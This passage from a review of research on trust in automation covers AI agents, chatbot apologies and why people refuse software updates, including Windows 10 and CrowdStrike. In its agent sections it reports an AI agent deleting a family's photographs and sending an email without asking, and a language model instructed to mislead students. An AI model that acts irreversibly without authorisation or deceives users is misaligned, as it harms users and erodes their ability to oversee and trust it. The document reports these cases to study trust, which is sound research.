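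These results conflict less with algorithm aversion than the names suggest, because the participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model. A new user may well trust an agent too much at first, so it matters whether experience corrects that trust.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that experience corrects misplaced trust in AI assistants only if people learn the right answers. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students,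 in half for others, and in none for a third group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

A model that had always been wrong persuaded students who disagreed with it 35% of the time by the fourth conversation, down from 56% in the first. On the fifth question, which the researchers chose because the students were unsure of it, the same model persuaded 61% of them, while a model with a perfect record persuaded 95%. In a second experiment, 128 students were not shown the correct answers, and the model's record made no detectable difference. Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, people followed the wrong one 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time.

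The students who got feedback could tell that a bad assistant was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9), although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them. In terms of Lee and See's three bases of trust, the students could judge performance but not purpose. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%), even though they got feedback on both.

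Users get feedback on only some of an agent's failures. They are likely to notice that a folder of photographs has disappeared, but may not notice a wrong figure in a reorganised spreadsheet for months. If Jones and colleagues' results carry over to agents, users will lose trust in an agent because of the failures they discover, which may not be the most common or the most serious.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

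Much of the research on repairing trust involves robots. In an experiment described in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered materials, later failed as scripted, and then showed a sad face and apologised. Average trust fell by 19.5 points to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. When the robot failed again in another task, its apology recovered 38% of the loss, and trust ended just below its level before participants worked with the robot.

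Other researchers have found a stronger decline with repetition. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to restore trust as failures accumulate. Promises are the riskiest, because a robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that tried a simpler repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that in experiments with repeated failures, none of the usual repairs brought trust back to its original level, though the next failure may have come too soon for them to work.

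The most reliable combination of trust repairs seems to be an explanation with an apology, which *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) ranks among the most effective repairs. The same paper cites evidence that people trust a robot more if it tries to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. Results conflict on whether the machine should accept blame. In one navigation experiment, blaming outside circumstances worked best, while other experimenters found that an apology accepting responsibility did better than a denial. The machine's design may explain some of the difference, since there is evidence that humanlike systems recover more trust by accepting blame and machinelike ones by blaming the environment.

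In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and they chose between pairs of apologies. Most preferred an apology that explained the cause of the mistake over a bare "I'm sorry". When the chatbot had shown gender bias, they favoured an apology that acknowledged the user's feelings, and when it had invented a citation, they had no clear preference. But every conversation ended with the chatbot correcting its mistake, and the participants were judging apologies to a fictional user. Their choices therefore show which wording people like, but are weak evidence of whether someone who had lost work would use the chatbot again.

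*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) provides evidence on actual use from an analysis of undergraduates' experiences with the chatbot. Apologies were the strongest predictor that a student would continue using ChatGPT, with a coefficient of 30.75, compared with 17.52 for help in applying a theory. However, an apology without a working correction predicted that the student would stop. The causation could partly run the other way, since students who keep using ChatGPT give it more occasions to apologise.

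If trust recovers mainly because the error is corrected, an agent's apology for deleting files will do little to restore it unless the files are recovered. After an agent deleted Nick Davidov's family photographs, it explained what had happened, but the photographs were recovered from Apple's backup.

### Actions taken without asking

An agent may change something before its user knows, whereas a wrong forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. Few experimenters have studied how people react to such changes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks in a session of about 45 minutes.

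In one task the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a draft. Average trust on that task was 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the others. The students' wish for the agent to ask first reached 4.65. All 20 students complained that it had sent the email without asking, though most considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted at all without explicit authorisation.

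Sending the email was part of the task, though, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it. The students also rated this task the least successful of the five, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the email. In a clearer example of an unrequested change, the agent planned a schedule and saved it as a file without mentioning it. Eight students were surprised, but average trust on that task was 3.85, in line with the rest. The students apparently minded an irreversible action much more than an unrequested one.

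That would predict a mild reaction to most unrequested changes and a severe one to those that are permanent or visible to other people. But the study had no version of the agent that asked before sending the email, so it can't separate the effect of not asking from the effects of whatever else made the email different. None of the students ruled out using the tool again.

People also seem to react less strongly to failures they have experienced than to ones they imagine. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of agents' failures and rate them. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the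 agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it tended to suggest clearer instructions and more manual checking.

Experiments that rely on written scenarios may therefore overstate how many people will restrict an agent after a failure. The difference could also arise because Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users of agents, who were unlikely to include people who had given up on agents after a disaster. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements by chatbots, 49% of participants reported no change in trust, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known that chatbots make things up, and probably lost trust when they read the survey's example.

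Most of these experiments lasted no longer than a single session, so they can show that people avoid a system just after it errs, but not whether they still avoid it a year later. *The Belief Update Gate* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

Laboratory experiments probably make trust look easier to recover than it is. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately misleading AI explanations, in which trust fell after a run of misleading explanations and was higher after a run of correct ones. But participants saw the correct explanations because the experimenters had scheduled them. Outside the laboratory, people can stop using a system after a bad experience and so never see it do well, which is known as the hot stove effect.

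## Interviews, surveys and computer logs on why people refuse updates

People who refuse software updates may have used the software for years, whereas laboratory participants who turn against an automated aid have usually used it for less than an hour. To learn how people come to refuse updates, Vaniea and colleagues interviewed 37 graduate students in non-technical subjects for an hour each. The students were aged 21 to 57, and all used Windows 7. The researchers asked each student to imagine five situations, such as a request to restart the browser in the middle of a task, and to describe any similar experiences. The scenarios mentioned only Windows and an unnamed browser, so the students brought up every other program themselves.

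People gave three main reasons for refusing updates: the update might change the program in ways they disliked, they couldn't tell whether it was worth the trouble, and the program already worked.

### iTunes, Java and Adobe Reader

The fear of unwelcome changes came up most often with iTunes 11, which removed the navigation sidebar. One student, whom the researchers call Lauren, found after an update that she could no longer manage the songs on her old iPod. She then refused all iTunes updates because she was "mad at them". Another worried that each new version would rearrange the layout again, and a third never installed the update because people online had complained about it. In *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi (2016) report that eight of 24 iTunes users stopped updating it after the redesign, although later updates left the layout alone.

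None of the students mentioned security in connection with iTunes, which they thought of as a music player. But iTunes also displays web pages in its store, and a specially written link can open it without the user meaning to. Version 10.7, which still had the sidebar, fixed 163 flaws, most of them in the part that displays web pages. On a PC with version 10.6, clicking a malicious link could have let an attacker install any software. Users who stayed on 10.7 to keep the sidebar had those fixes but would miss all later ones.

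The students mostly didn't know what they were updating when they updated Java. It runs in the background and lets other programs work, so they rarely noticed it except when it prompted them to update. Early in 2013, shortly before the interviews, its developers released four updates in six weeks to fix serious flaws, compared with the usual one about every two months. The students noticed only the repeated prompts, which annoyed them. One deleted Java, reinstalled it when a website required it, and planned to delete it again if another prompt appeared. Those who looked for advice online found some forums that recommended regular updates and others that recommended removing Java.

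Adobe Reader was the main example of a program that already worked. One student never updated it because he couldn't see what an update would add to a program for viewing PDF files. Yet document viewers were the third most common route for attacks on Windows computers, just behind Java.

Some students distinguished between kinds of software. One kept his antivirus program up to date while avoiding other updates. His trust had what Lee and See call functional specificity, but he chose the wrong updates to avoid, since attackers mostly got in through ordinary programs.

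Vaniea and colleagues suggest separating security updates from the rest, but doubt that this would be enough. Most users can't tell the two kinds apart, and someone who has given up on a program's updates would probably refuse both. Most update prompts also gave the students almost no information about what would happen after they clicked "Install", so they could accept blindly, take time to research the update, or refuse. Some thought refusing was the least risky option.

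### What the same people's computers were doing

Interviews can't show whether computers behave as their owners describe, so Wash and colleagues had the 37 students bring their laptops. The researchers ran a script that copied the Windows Update settings and up to 17 months of logs, then compared these records with what the students said they believed and wanted.

Twenty-eight of the 37 people misunderstood either how Windows handled updates or when their updates were installed. The table shows what they believed about the automatic update setting.

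| What the student believed | What the computer did | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Windows only announced updates | Installed them automatically | 14 |
| Windows downloaded updates, then asked | Installed them automatically if the student didn't | 5 |
| Automatic updates were off | Installed them automatically | 4 |
| Automatic updates were on | Did not install them automatically | 2 |
| The correct setting | Installed them automatically (8) or only announced them (4) | 12 |

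The five who thought Windows would ask first were nearly right. They usually installed updates themselves before the automatic installation at 3 a.m., so they had little chance to find out that it existed.

Wash and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the automation itself. Windows did most of the updating out of sight, and its designers had made the settings hard to find to discourage people from changing them. This lack of visible information misled two users about their own computers. Will, a student, found that updates made his computer very slow, and he thought he had stopped it from updating everything automatically. It still had the default setting and had installed every available update. Nicole considered urgent updates important and believed that hers were automatic, but automatic updating was off.

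Some students also misjudged their own habits. Twenty-two wanted to install updates by hand at a convenient time, but only eight did so. Another eight kept putting off the updates until Windows installed them, and six interrupted their work to install them promptly. A clearer explanation of the settings wouldn't have corrected these students' mistakes about their own behavior.

Wash and colleagues suspect that people learn to manage updates by making decisions about them, and that automation has taken away most of that practice. This resembles Bainbridge's argument about operators' lost skills. But the study had no comparison group of people who handled all their updates by hand, so it can't show that automation caused the confusion.

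### Would better controls make people safer?

Of the 37 students, 35 described clearly what they wanted their computers to do, and 14 of those had computers that did it. Eight of the 14 installed updates promptly, three had switched to notifications because they hated forced restarts, and three were content to wait until Windows installed the updates. The other 21 had computers that behaved differently from what they intended, with 12 more secure than intended and nine less secure.

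This result is uncomfortable for designers who expect clearer controls to improve security. If Windows had done exactly what each student wanted, nine would have become more secure and 12 less secure. A better settings screen would have shown Nicole that her updates were off, but it would also have shown Will that his were still on.

The counts don't show the overall effect on security, because a small delay is counted the same as a computer with no updates. Of the nine students who were less secure than they intended, three had almost no updates installed, while the other six had only waited for the automatic installation. Among the 12 who were more secure than they intended, two wanted automatic updates off and another wanted to postpone them indefinitely. But James, also in this group, meant to wait for a convenient time and in fact installed every update within 24 hours. Waiting would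 have made him only slightly less secure. If everyone had got their wish, perhaps only about three people on each side would have become much more or much less secure, which is too few to show whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

Mathur, Engel and colleagues (2016) argue in *They Keep Coming Back Like Zombies* that people want fewer updates because updating is such a bad experience, and that a better experience would change what they want. This is another objection to Wash and colleagues' calculation, which takes people's wishes as fixed. Will's case fits the objection. He wanted to stop updates because they slowed his computer.

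Mathur and colleagues based their argument partly on interviews with 30 American users of Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Twenty-two complained of notifications at bad moments, and 19 put off updates that they expected to require a restart. Sixteen had lost features or run into compatibility problems, and 16 disliked changes to the interface. One of them erased documents he needed because an update had swapped the "confirm" and "cancel" buttons in a program he often used.

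The researchers then designed an alternative and tested it with 22 Mac users. Updates would install silently after a waiting period, such as 24 hours, unless the user cancelled them. Users could also check other people's ratings and a list of known compatibility problems. About half the testers preferred this to existing systems because it would interrupt them less. The rest wanted more involvement, particularly with programs they relied on.

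The testers clicked through a PowerPoint mock-up, so their reactions show what people like but not whether they would install more updates. The split suggests that no single default would please everyone. Several of those who wanted more say would accept silent updates from vendors they trusted or for programs that mattered less to them.

### Delay is more common than refusal

The students who swore off iTunes updates may have reacted more strongly to a bad update than most people do. Vaniea and Rashidi asked 307 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to describe a memorable update and then a contrasting one. Of the 592 usable stories, 25 described giving up on updates altogether, and 88 described delaying an update or skipping one for a later version. Even after bad experiences, people were generally open to future updates, though more likely to research them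 first.

In the first round of stories, 61 people had not installed the update, and they could give several reasons. The most common, given by 17 people, was that they were satisfied with the version they had. Thirteen expected disruption, 13 didn't trust the update, and 13 cited compatibility problems. Of the 242 people who had installed the update, 118 said they always did so and 58 said they had no choice. Only 49 gave security as a reason.

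Many people who delayed updates were waiting for others to find the faults. One waited a few days before each Windows update in case anyone reported bugs, and another skipped a phone update that reportedly drained the battery, then installed the next one. Waiting is a sensible way to reduce the risk from faulty updates, but it leaves known security flaws unpatched and works only if other people install the update first.

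People who refused an update because of bad reviews tended to remember refusing as a good experience, since they believed they had avoided trouble. They could not know whether the update would have harmed their own device, and this lack of feedback produces the hot stove effect.

Some people turned off automatic updates after a single incident. A Windows 8 user was in the middle of a well-paid online job when the computer restarted to install an update. The job expired during the update, which took about an hour, and the user then looked up how to disable automatic updates. Another person lost work when Windows restarted and took the blame for not having turned updates off.

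A third user found that Adobe's Flash Player, a program for playing web videos, had stopped working in the browser and needed an update to run. The user blocked Adobe's updates and altered the browser to run the old version. Disabling an outdated Flash Player was probably a security measure. If so, the workaround removed a security check as well as the automatic updates, and the user kept watching videos with software judged unsafe.

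A few people suspected the updates themselves. Seven stories mentioned viruses, and one person refused a Windows update after reading that attackers had exploited Microsoft's update system. Others objected to extra software that came with updates, such as a browser toolbar that the Java installer offered. Some people thought the toolbar was malicious, and Microsoft's antivirus program removed certain versions of it. Vendors who bundled such extras with security updates gave users a reasonable motive to avoid the updates.

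The stories can't show how common any of this is, because Vaniea and Rashidi asked for memorable experiences, not typical ones. More than a quarter of the participants had worked in technical jobs, which may explain why only ten of the 58 stories about trouble with an installer ended with the person giving up.

### Who turns automatic updates off

People who refuse automatic updates can still care about security. Mathur and Chetty (2017), in *Impact of User Characteristics on Attitudes Towards Automatic Mobile Application Updates*, surveyed Android phone users. Those who avoided automatic app updates were more likely to have had bad experiences with updates, but they also tended to take fewer risks and to be more proactive about security. A cautious person may see an unsupervised change as a risk. People's comfort with automatic updates also depended on how much they trusted the app, so some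 were judging app by app rather than rejecting automation in general.

Bad experiences may have led these users to turn off automatic updates, but the survey can't establish this. People who approve each update by hand may also notice more of the faults, because they know when something has changed.

Most people leave automatic updates on, at least on phones. Fassl, Neumayr and colleagues, in *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices*, asked 91 people in Germany for screenshots of their settings. Automatic app updates were on for 79 of them and off for ten, and the other two sent no usable screenshot. The researchers had earlier questioned 52 people outside a university dining hall, and more than a third of the iPhone users among them had turned automatic app updates off. The most common reasons were wanting to control what was on the phone and concern about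 data use. Some people wanted to choose when to install updates because earlier ones had introduced bugs or lost their data.

Fassl and colleagues also checked whether people blocked automatic updates by charging their phones away from Wi-Fi. Phones normally install these updates while charging on Wi-Fi, so this would work without changing any setting. The researchers found no sign of it, and 80% of the online participants were usually on Wi-Fi at the time when they usually charged their phones.

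Windows 10 Home gave people less opportunity to refuse updates, although they could set "active hours" during which the computer would not restart. *An analysis of perceptions and support for Windows 10 Home Edition update* (Morris, Becker and Parkin, 2020) examined how well people understood such controls. TechTarget's *Academics Say MS Updates Confuse Win10 Home Users*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, reports that half the people surveyed had experienced unexpected restarts and only 28% knew that Windows could restart outside active hours. Respondents also thought that updates mainly added features, whereas the monthly ones mostly fix bugs.

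Android users who had had bad experiences with updates were more likely to turn automatic updates off. On Windows 10 Home, where that was harder, people who had had bad experiences were less likely to believe they could control the process. Bad experiences may therefore lead people to stop using automatic updates where they can refuse them, and to become resigned to them where they can't. But on Windows the causation could also run the other way, since people who don't know about the controls are more likely to be surprised by a restart.

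Windows also gave no estimate of how long a monthly or feature update would take, and its progress indicator could move unevenly. In the researchers' test, a monthly update took 12 minutes and a feature update took nearly two and a half hours, according to Computerworld's *Researchers rip Microsoft over Windows 10 update restarts*. Someone who expected another 12-minute update might have thought the PC was stuck and interrupted the installation, which could cause problems.

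### Administrators who test and wait

The experience of professional administrators makes it hard to dismiss the fear of bad updates as ignorance. Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17 for *Keepers of the Machines*. Of the 98 who answered a question about faulty updates, 96 had encountered them. Fifty-four met them infrequently, 36 every few rounds of updates, and six in most rounds. These figures rely on memory, and the researchers recruited many participants through Reddit and a professional conference.

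At least 83 of the 102 administrators responded by testing updates before installing them everywhere. Forty-three released an update to one group of machines at a time, and 30 kept separate machines for testing. One described installing updates on unimportant machines and letting them "bake" for a month or more.

This approach lets an administrator limit the damage from a bad update without refusing all updates. It also avoids the hot stove effect, because an administrator with a test group keeps seeing how updates perform and can regain confidence if they improve. A home user who waits for reviews gets some of the same benefit, but the reviews come from strangers whose machines may have different software and hardware.

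The drawback is delay, which for some administrators lasted weeks or months. They often updated production machines, the ones that do an organisation's real work, last. This protects the machines whose failure would do the most damage, but attackers can often reach those machines because they communicate with the outside world.

When an installed update caused problems that testing had missed, 48 of the administrators would uninstall it and 35 would restore an earlier copy of the system. Either step can bring back the flaw that the update fixed. Only 15 tried to work around the problem and keep the update. One interviewee had stopped updating production machines because the updates had become more trouble than they were worth.

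Administrators were also more selective than the students. Ninety-seven regularly installed security updates, but 63 regularly installed other updates. One explained that "new features mean new problems". But bundling security fixes with new features often made it hard to act on this preference.

Some administrators delayed updates for reasons unrelated to their own trust in them. One participant expected to lose their job if they installed updates before convincing management, and another had to defend Windows updates to managers who considered them untrustworthy. In an organisation, one manager's distrust can keep fixes off hundreds of machines, even when the users and administrators of those machines want them.

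### How far to trust these accounts

The researchers did not randomly assign bad updates, so they can't separate the effects of a bad update from the effects of other differences between people. Someone with an old computer might have more failed installations and also find every update slow. Someone who dislikes change might remember bad updates more vividly and also refuse more updates. A vendor could test this by giving a redesign to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half installed the next security update.

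Most of the evidence also depends on what people say about themselves. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared such statements with records of 517,932 updates on Windows computers. They showed 2,092 people the messages that had announced 11 of these updates, for Flash Player, Firefox, Adobe Reader and the Opera browser. People advised a friend to install the update immediately and expected to install it themselves within a week, but most of the computers in the records had taken a few weeks.

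In both the survey and the computer records, people who usually updated quickly also tended to install the new update sooner, but the effect was medium-sized in the survey and small in the records. Other links between people's attitudes and their updating, such as those on Android, could also be weaker in practice than they appear in surveys.

Surveys were less reliable on details. For example, when a message mentioned a restart, people's answers did not match the measured behaviour in any consistent way. Respondents may not have read the messages closely, or may not know what influences their decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about the 19 interviewees who told Mathur and colleagues that they put off updates requiring a restart, although they were describing general habits rather than reacting to a message's wording.

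The comparison also excluded people who said they would not install the update, the group most relevant here. They included 138 survey participants from Mechanical Turk and 64 from a panel chosen to resemble the US population. Redmiles and colleagues left them out because the computer records covered only machines that had eventually installed the updates. Their results therefore show that surveys give a rough idea of how quickly people update, but not whether those who say they will refuse actually do.

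## Case reports of forced Windows updates and failed drivers, 2015 to 2026

Case reports supplement surveys and computer logs by recording, in order, what a vendor changed, what notice it gave, what went wrong, and what users and the vendor did next. They can show that a reaction happens but not how common it is, because people whose PCs break are much more likely to post about an update than people whose PCs restart normally. In the reader comments under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11*, one person guesses that 75% of updates cause more problems than they solve and another reports no trouble with them in 26 years, but neither comment is evidence about the average PC.

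### Windows 10 and the end of refusal

Microsoft released Windows 10 on 29 July 2015. The Home edition lacked the settings that let Windows 7 users turn updates off or approve each one. Home PCs installed whatever Microsoft sent, including new features and drivers, and owners could choose little more than when to restart. Owners of the Pro edition could delay new features for some months, and large organisations had more control. Anyone who accepted the licence agreed to receive automatic updates without further notice.

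The policy of forcing updates had a sensible aim. Some owners of older Windows versions had turned updates off and left them off, so their PCs kept flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. One of the Tom's Hardware readers defends forced updates for this reason and blames the people who advised others to turn updates off.

The most familiar harm was lost time or work. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of forced restarts during meetings and games. TechRadar's *Microsoft is finally giving us full control over Windows 11 updates* describes "cup of coffee" updates, in which someone leaves a PC for 10 or 15 minutes and returns to find it partway through an update it started by itself.

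Over the next few years, Microsoft gave users back some control. In 2016 it introduced active hours to limit restarts. In 2019 it let Home users pause updates for up to 35 days, after which they had to install the waiting updates before pausing again. Digital Citizen's *Windows 11 Finally Lets You Pause Updates Indefinitely* (2026) points out that owners of the Pro and Enterprise editions could defer updates for months. Home users therefore had the least choice, and they were also the least likely to have a spare machine for testing, unlike the administrators Li and colleagues surveyed.

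Windows update controls did not always work as labeled. *Microsoft fixes the Windows 11 trap that installs updates* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that Windows would install important updates even after its writer had paused updates before a trip and clicked "Shut down". For years, the "Update and shut down" button sometimes restarted the PC instead of turning it off, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 finally fixes the long-broken “Update and shut down” option*, and many people assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Microsoft corrected this fault in November 2025.

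These faults were minor, but they made it hard for people to learn what each button did. Unpredictable faults can badly damage trust even when they are small.

### The campaign to install Windows 10

Microsoft offered Windows 10 free for a year to most owners of Windows 7 and 8.1. It advertised the offer through an app called Get Windows 10, which it delivered through Windows Update, which also carries security fixes. In September 2015 it confirmed that it was downloading several gigabytes of installation files to PCs whose owners had not asked for them. In February 2016 it changed the upgrade's label from "optional" to "recommended", so the upgrade began automatically on the many PCs that installed recommended updates automatically. Microsoft said that Windows would still ask the owner before replacing the old system.

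By May 2016 the notice had become a window that gave the date and time of the upgrade. Clicking the red X closed the window but left the upgrade scheduled. To cancel it, the user had to find a link in the text. Windows users had long taken the X to mean "no" or "not now", so some who thought they had refused later found a new operating system on their PC. Microsoft defended the window by saying that it stated the schedule and that owners could return to their old version within 31 days.

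The best-documented harm from the campaign began in August 2015, when a PC that Teri Goldstein used to run a travel agency in Sausalito, California, tried to install Windows 10. The installation failed, and the computer slowed down, crashed and was unusable for days at a time, The Seattle Times reported in June 2016. Goldstein told the newspaper that nobody had asked her whether she wanted the update. When Microsoft's support staff could not repair the damage, she sued in small-claims court for lost income and the cost of a new computer, and won $10,000. Microsoft denied wrongdoing but dropped its appeal, saying it wanted to avoid further legal costs.

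The award is stronger evidence than a forum post because a court heard both sides. But it concerns one machine and set no precedent, and most people whose upgrade went wrong probably thought a lawsuit was not worth the trouble.

Users who wanted to stay on their old version of Windows resisted the upgrade in different ways, some of which left them without security fixes. In March 2016 the security researcher Steve Gibson released Never10, a small program that blocked the upgrade but allowed other updates. Other people turned off Windows Update entirely. PCWorld reported in May 2016 that users were giving up critical security fixes to avoid Windows 10, but it did not say how many.

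In late June 2016 Microsoft introduced a new window with a button for declining the free Windows 10 upgrade, and it stopped treating a click on the red X that closed the window as consent. The free offer ended a month later. That December Chris Capossela, then Microsoft's head of marketing, admitted that the company had gone too far with the X. He said that it had realised this within hours but needed about two weeks to fix it.

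### The update that deleted files

On 2 October 2018, Microsoft released Windows 10 version 1809, known as the October 2018 Update. Microsoft stopped distributing it within days because some users' documents and photographs had disappeared.

The October update deleted files while removing duplicate folders, because some users had complained about empty duplicates after an earlier update. Windows lets people move standard folders such as Documents and Pictures to another location, for example a second drive, which can leave the original folder behind. The update deleted these originals, but some still contained files because their owners had changed the folder's location without moving its contents. The agent that deleted the Davidov family's photographs made a similar mistake.

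Users had no warning that the update would delete files. Most had started the installation themselves by clicking "Check for updates", though they may have only wanted to see what was available. Microsoft had not yet begun to send the update out automatically, so the case is a poor example of harm from forced installation. If Microsoft had sent it to everyone on the first day, many more people would probably have lost files.

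Microsoft put reports of lost data at one in 10,000 installations. About 700 million devices ran Windows 10 at the time, so the same rate across all of them would have meant roughly 70,000 reports. The true rate of data loss may have been higher, since the figure includes only people who noticed a loss and reported it.

Volunteer testers had reported missing files through the Feedback Hub app months before the release, but their reports got too few votes from other users to stand out. A rare fault that destroys files attracts fewer votes than a common annoyance, so vote counts were a poor guide to severity. Microsoft later let testers mark how severe a problem was.

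Microsoft told affected users to stop using their PCs, because new files might overwrite the deleted ones, and to call its support line, which could not guarantee recovery. It released a corrected version on 13 November. In 2019, it gave Home users the 35-day pause. It also let people choose when to start a major feature update, unless their version of Windows was close to the end of support. The timing suggests that the deletions contributed to these changes, but Microsoft had also been hearing complaints about restarts for years.

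### How people got around the policy

Some users who could not refuse updates through the settings found workarounds, which spread through forums and advice columns. The mildest was to mark the internet connection as "metered", a setting meant for people who pay by the amount of data they use. Windows then postpones most large downloads, but since 2017 it has still downloaded some updates that Microsoft considers essential. Other programs may also hold back their own downloads.

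A more drastic workaround was to disable the background service that fetches updates, which stops security fixes as well as redesigns and drivers. This may not last, because in 2018 Microsoft added a component that repairs damaged parts of the update system and can turn the service back on. Malware also disables updates, and its interference is hard to distinguish automatically from an owner's deliberate choice, so Windows could reverse that choice too.

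Third-party blocking tools vary in how much they block. Some, like Never10, stop one upgrade, while others disable the whole update system or cut the PC off from Microsoft's servers. These tools often need administrator rights, so someone who distrusts Microsoft's changes may give a little-known developer the power to make equally deep ones.

People who use any of these methods can also forget about them. A pause expires, but a disabled service or a blocking tool may stay in place long after the faulty update that prompted it. Reactance theory would predict that people turn to stronger workarounds as a vendor closes the weaker ones, and the history of Windows 10 fits that prediction. But the same determined minority may have tried each method in turn, and forum posts can't show which explanation is right.

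### Why a faulty driver can stop a machine

A processor runs code at different levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own area of memory. If a word processor tries to read memory that doesn't belong to it, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. The core of the operating system, called the kernel, runs in kernel mode with access to the whole machine, and many drivers run there too. If one of these drivers tries to read memory it shouldn't, it may also have damaged other parts of the system, so Windows stops the computer to prevent further damage and shows an error on the blue screen. If the driver loads whenever the PC starts, the PC may crash every time.

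In July 2015, just before the release of Windows 10, Forbes reported that Windows Update was replacing some people's Nvidia graphics drivers with a different version from the one Nvidia's own updating program had installed. Some of these users then had trouble with multiple monitors. If they removed the driver, Windows Update would install it again. Microsoft published a small tool that let users hide an unwanted update or driver so that Windows would not install it, but they had to know the tool existed and download it separately.

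In October 2018 Intel mistakenly released a sound driver through Windows Update to PCs it did not suit, and some of them lost their sound. Their owners had not asked for a new driver and had little reason to suspect that one was the cause. Microsoft then removed the driver with another automatic update. Anyone who had blocked all updates after losing sound would not have received this fix.

Users can easily blame the wrong company for a failed driver. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) acknowledges that customers experience a failed driver as a problem with the device, whatever the real cause. It also reports that thousands of companies contribute to tens of thousands of driver families in active use. Few users could form a separate opinion of each supplier, so a bad driver from one is likely to reduce trust in Windows or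 in updates generally.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The largest failure of this kind came from an update sent by the security company CrowdStrike, not through Windows Update. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack and runs partly in the kernel. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a new data file describing what to look for. The software expected 21 values but received 20, and when it tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have. Windows crashed, restarted, loaded Falcon and crashed again.

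Microsoft estimated that the failure hit 8.5 million devices, which *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts at less than 1% of all Windows machines. But the affected machines were concentrated in organisations that many people depend on. *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown* (Foley, 2024) lists airlines, hospitals, banks, trains, broadcasters and shops among the organisations affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

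CrowdStrike already let customers run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would meet any new faults first. But this choice applied only to the program and not to its data files, so administrators who had deliberately stayed behind received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. They may well have believed that their delay covered every change CrowdStrike could make.

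CrowdStrike responded by adding steps to its internal review of updates, as Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024) reports. It also began to release data files in stages and let customers decide when and where to install them, so customers could put these files through the same test groups as other updates. But the files describe new attacks, so delaying them by a week also delays detection of those attacks by a week.

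Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. It alleged that it had turned off CrowdStrike's automatic updates but received the faulty one anyway. Its claims included computer trespass, which treats the unapproved change itself as a wrong, whether or not the file was faulty. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead without deciding whether the claims, which CrowdStrike disputes, were true.

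Few customers seem to have left immediately. CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate of 97% for the quarter that ended in October 2024, so it had lost about 3% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. This doesn't show that they still trusted it, because many had multi-year contracts, replacing security software on thousands of machines is hard, and CrowdStrike offered generous terms to those who stayed. Home users could stop installing Windows updates after one bad restart with almost no immediate consequences, whereas a large company that drops its security software has to find a substitute.

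Microsoft has since tried to reduce the damage that one security product can do. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), dated 17 November, announced that security companies could now use a new set of Windows functions to watch files and programs, and to block suspicious activity, without running their own code in the kernel. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use these functions by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. But CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the functions as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will apparently keep some code in the kernel.

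### The reversal of 2026

In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (20 March 2026), Microsoft's head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, promised that people would be able to pause updates "for as long as you need", and to restart or shut down without installing them. Davuluri also promised one restart a month, an option to skip updates while setting up a new PC, and fewer buttons for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

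Davuluri called reliability "the bedrock of trust", but much of the plan for updates concerned choice and notice.

An update that Microsoft released on 14 April put some Windows 11 PCs into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to Notebookcheck (2026). People whose PCs still worked were advised to pause updates while Microsoft investigated. Those who did were responding to a known fault, and a temporary pause was the mildest way to avoid it.

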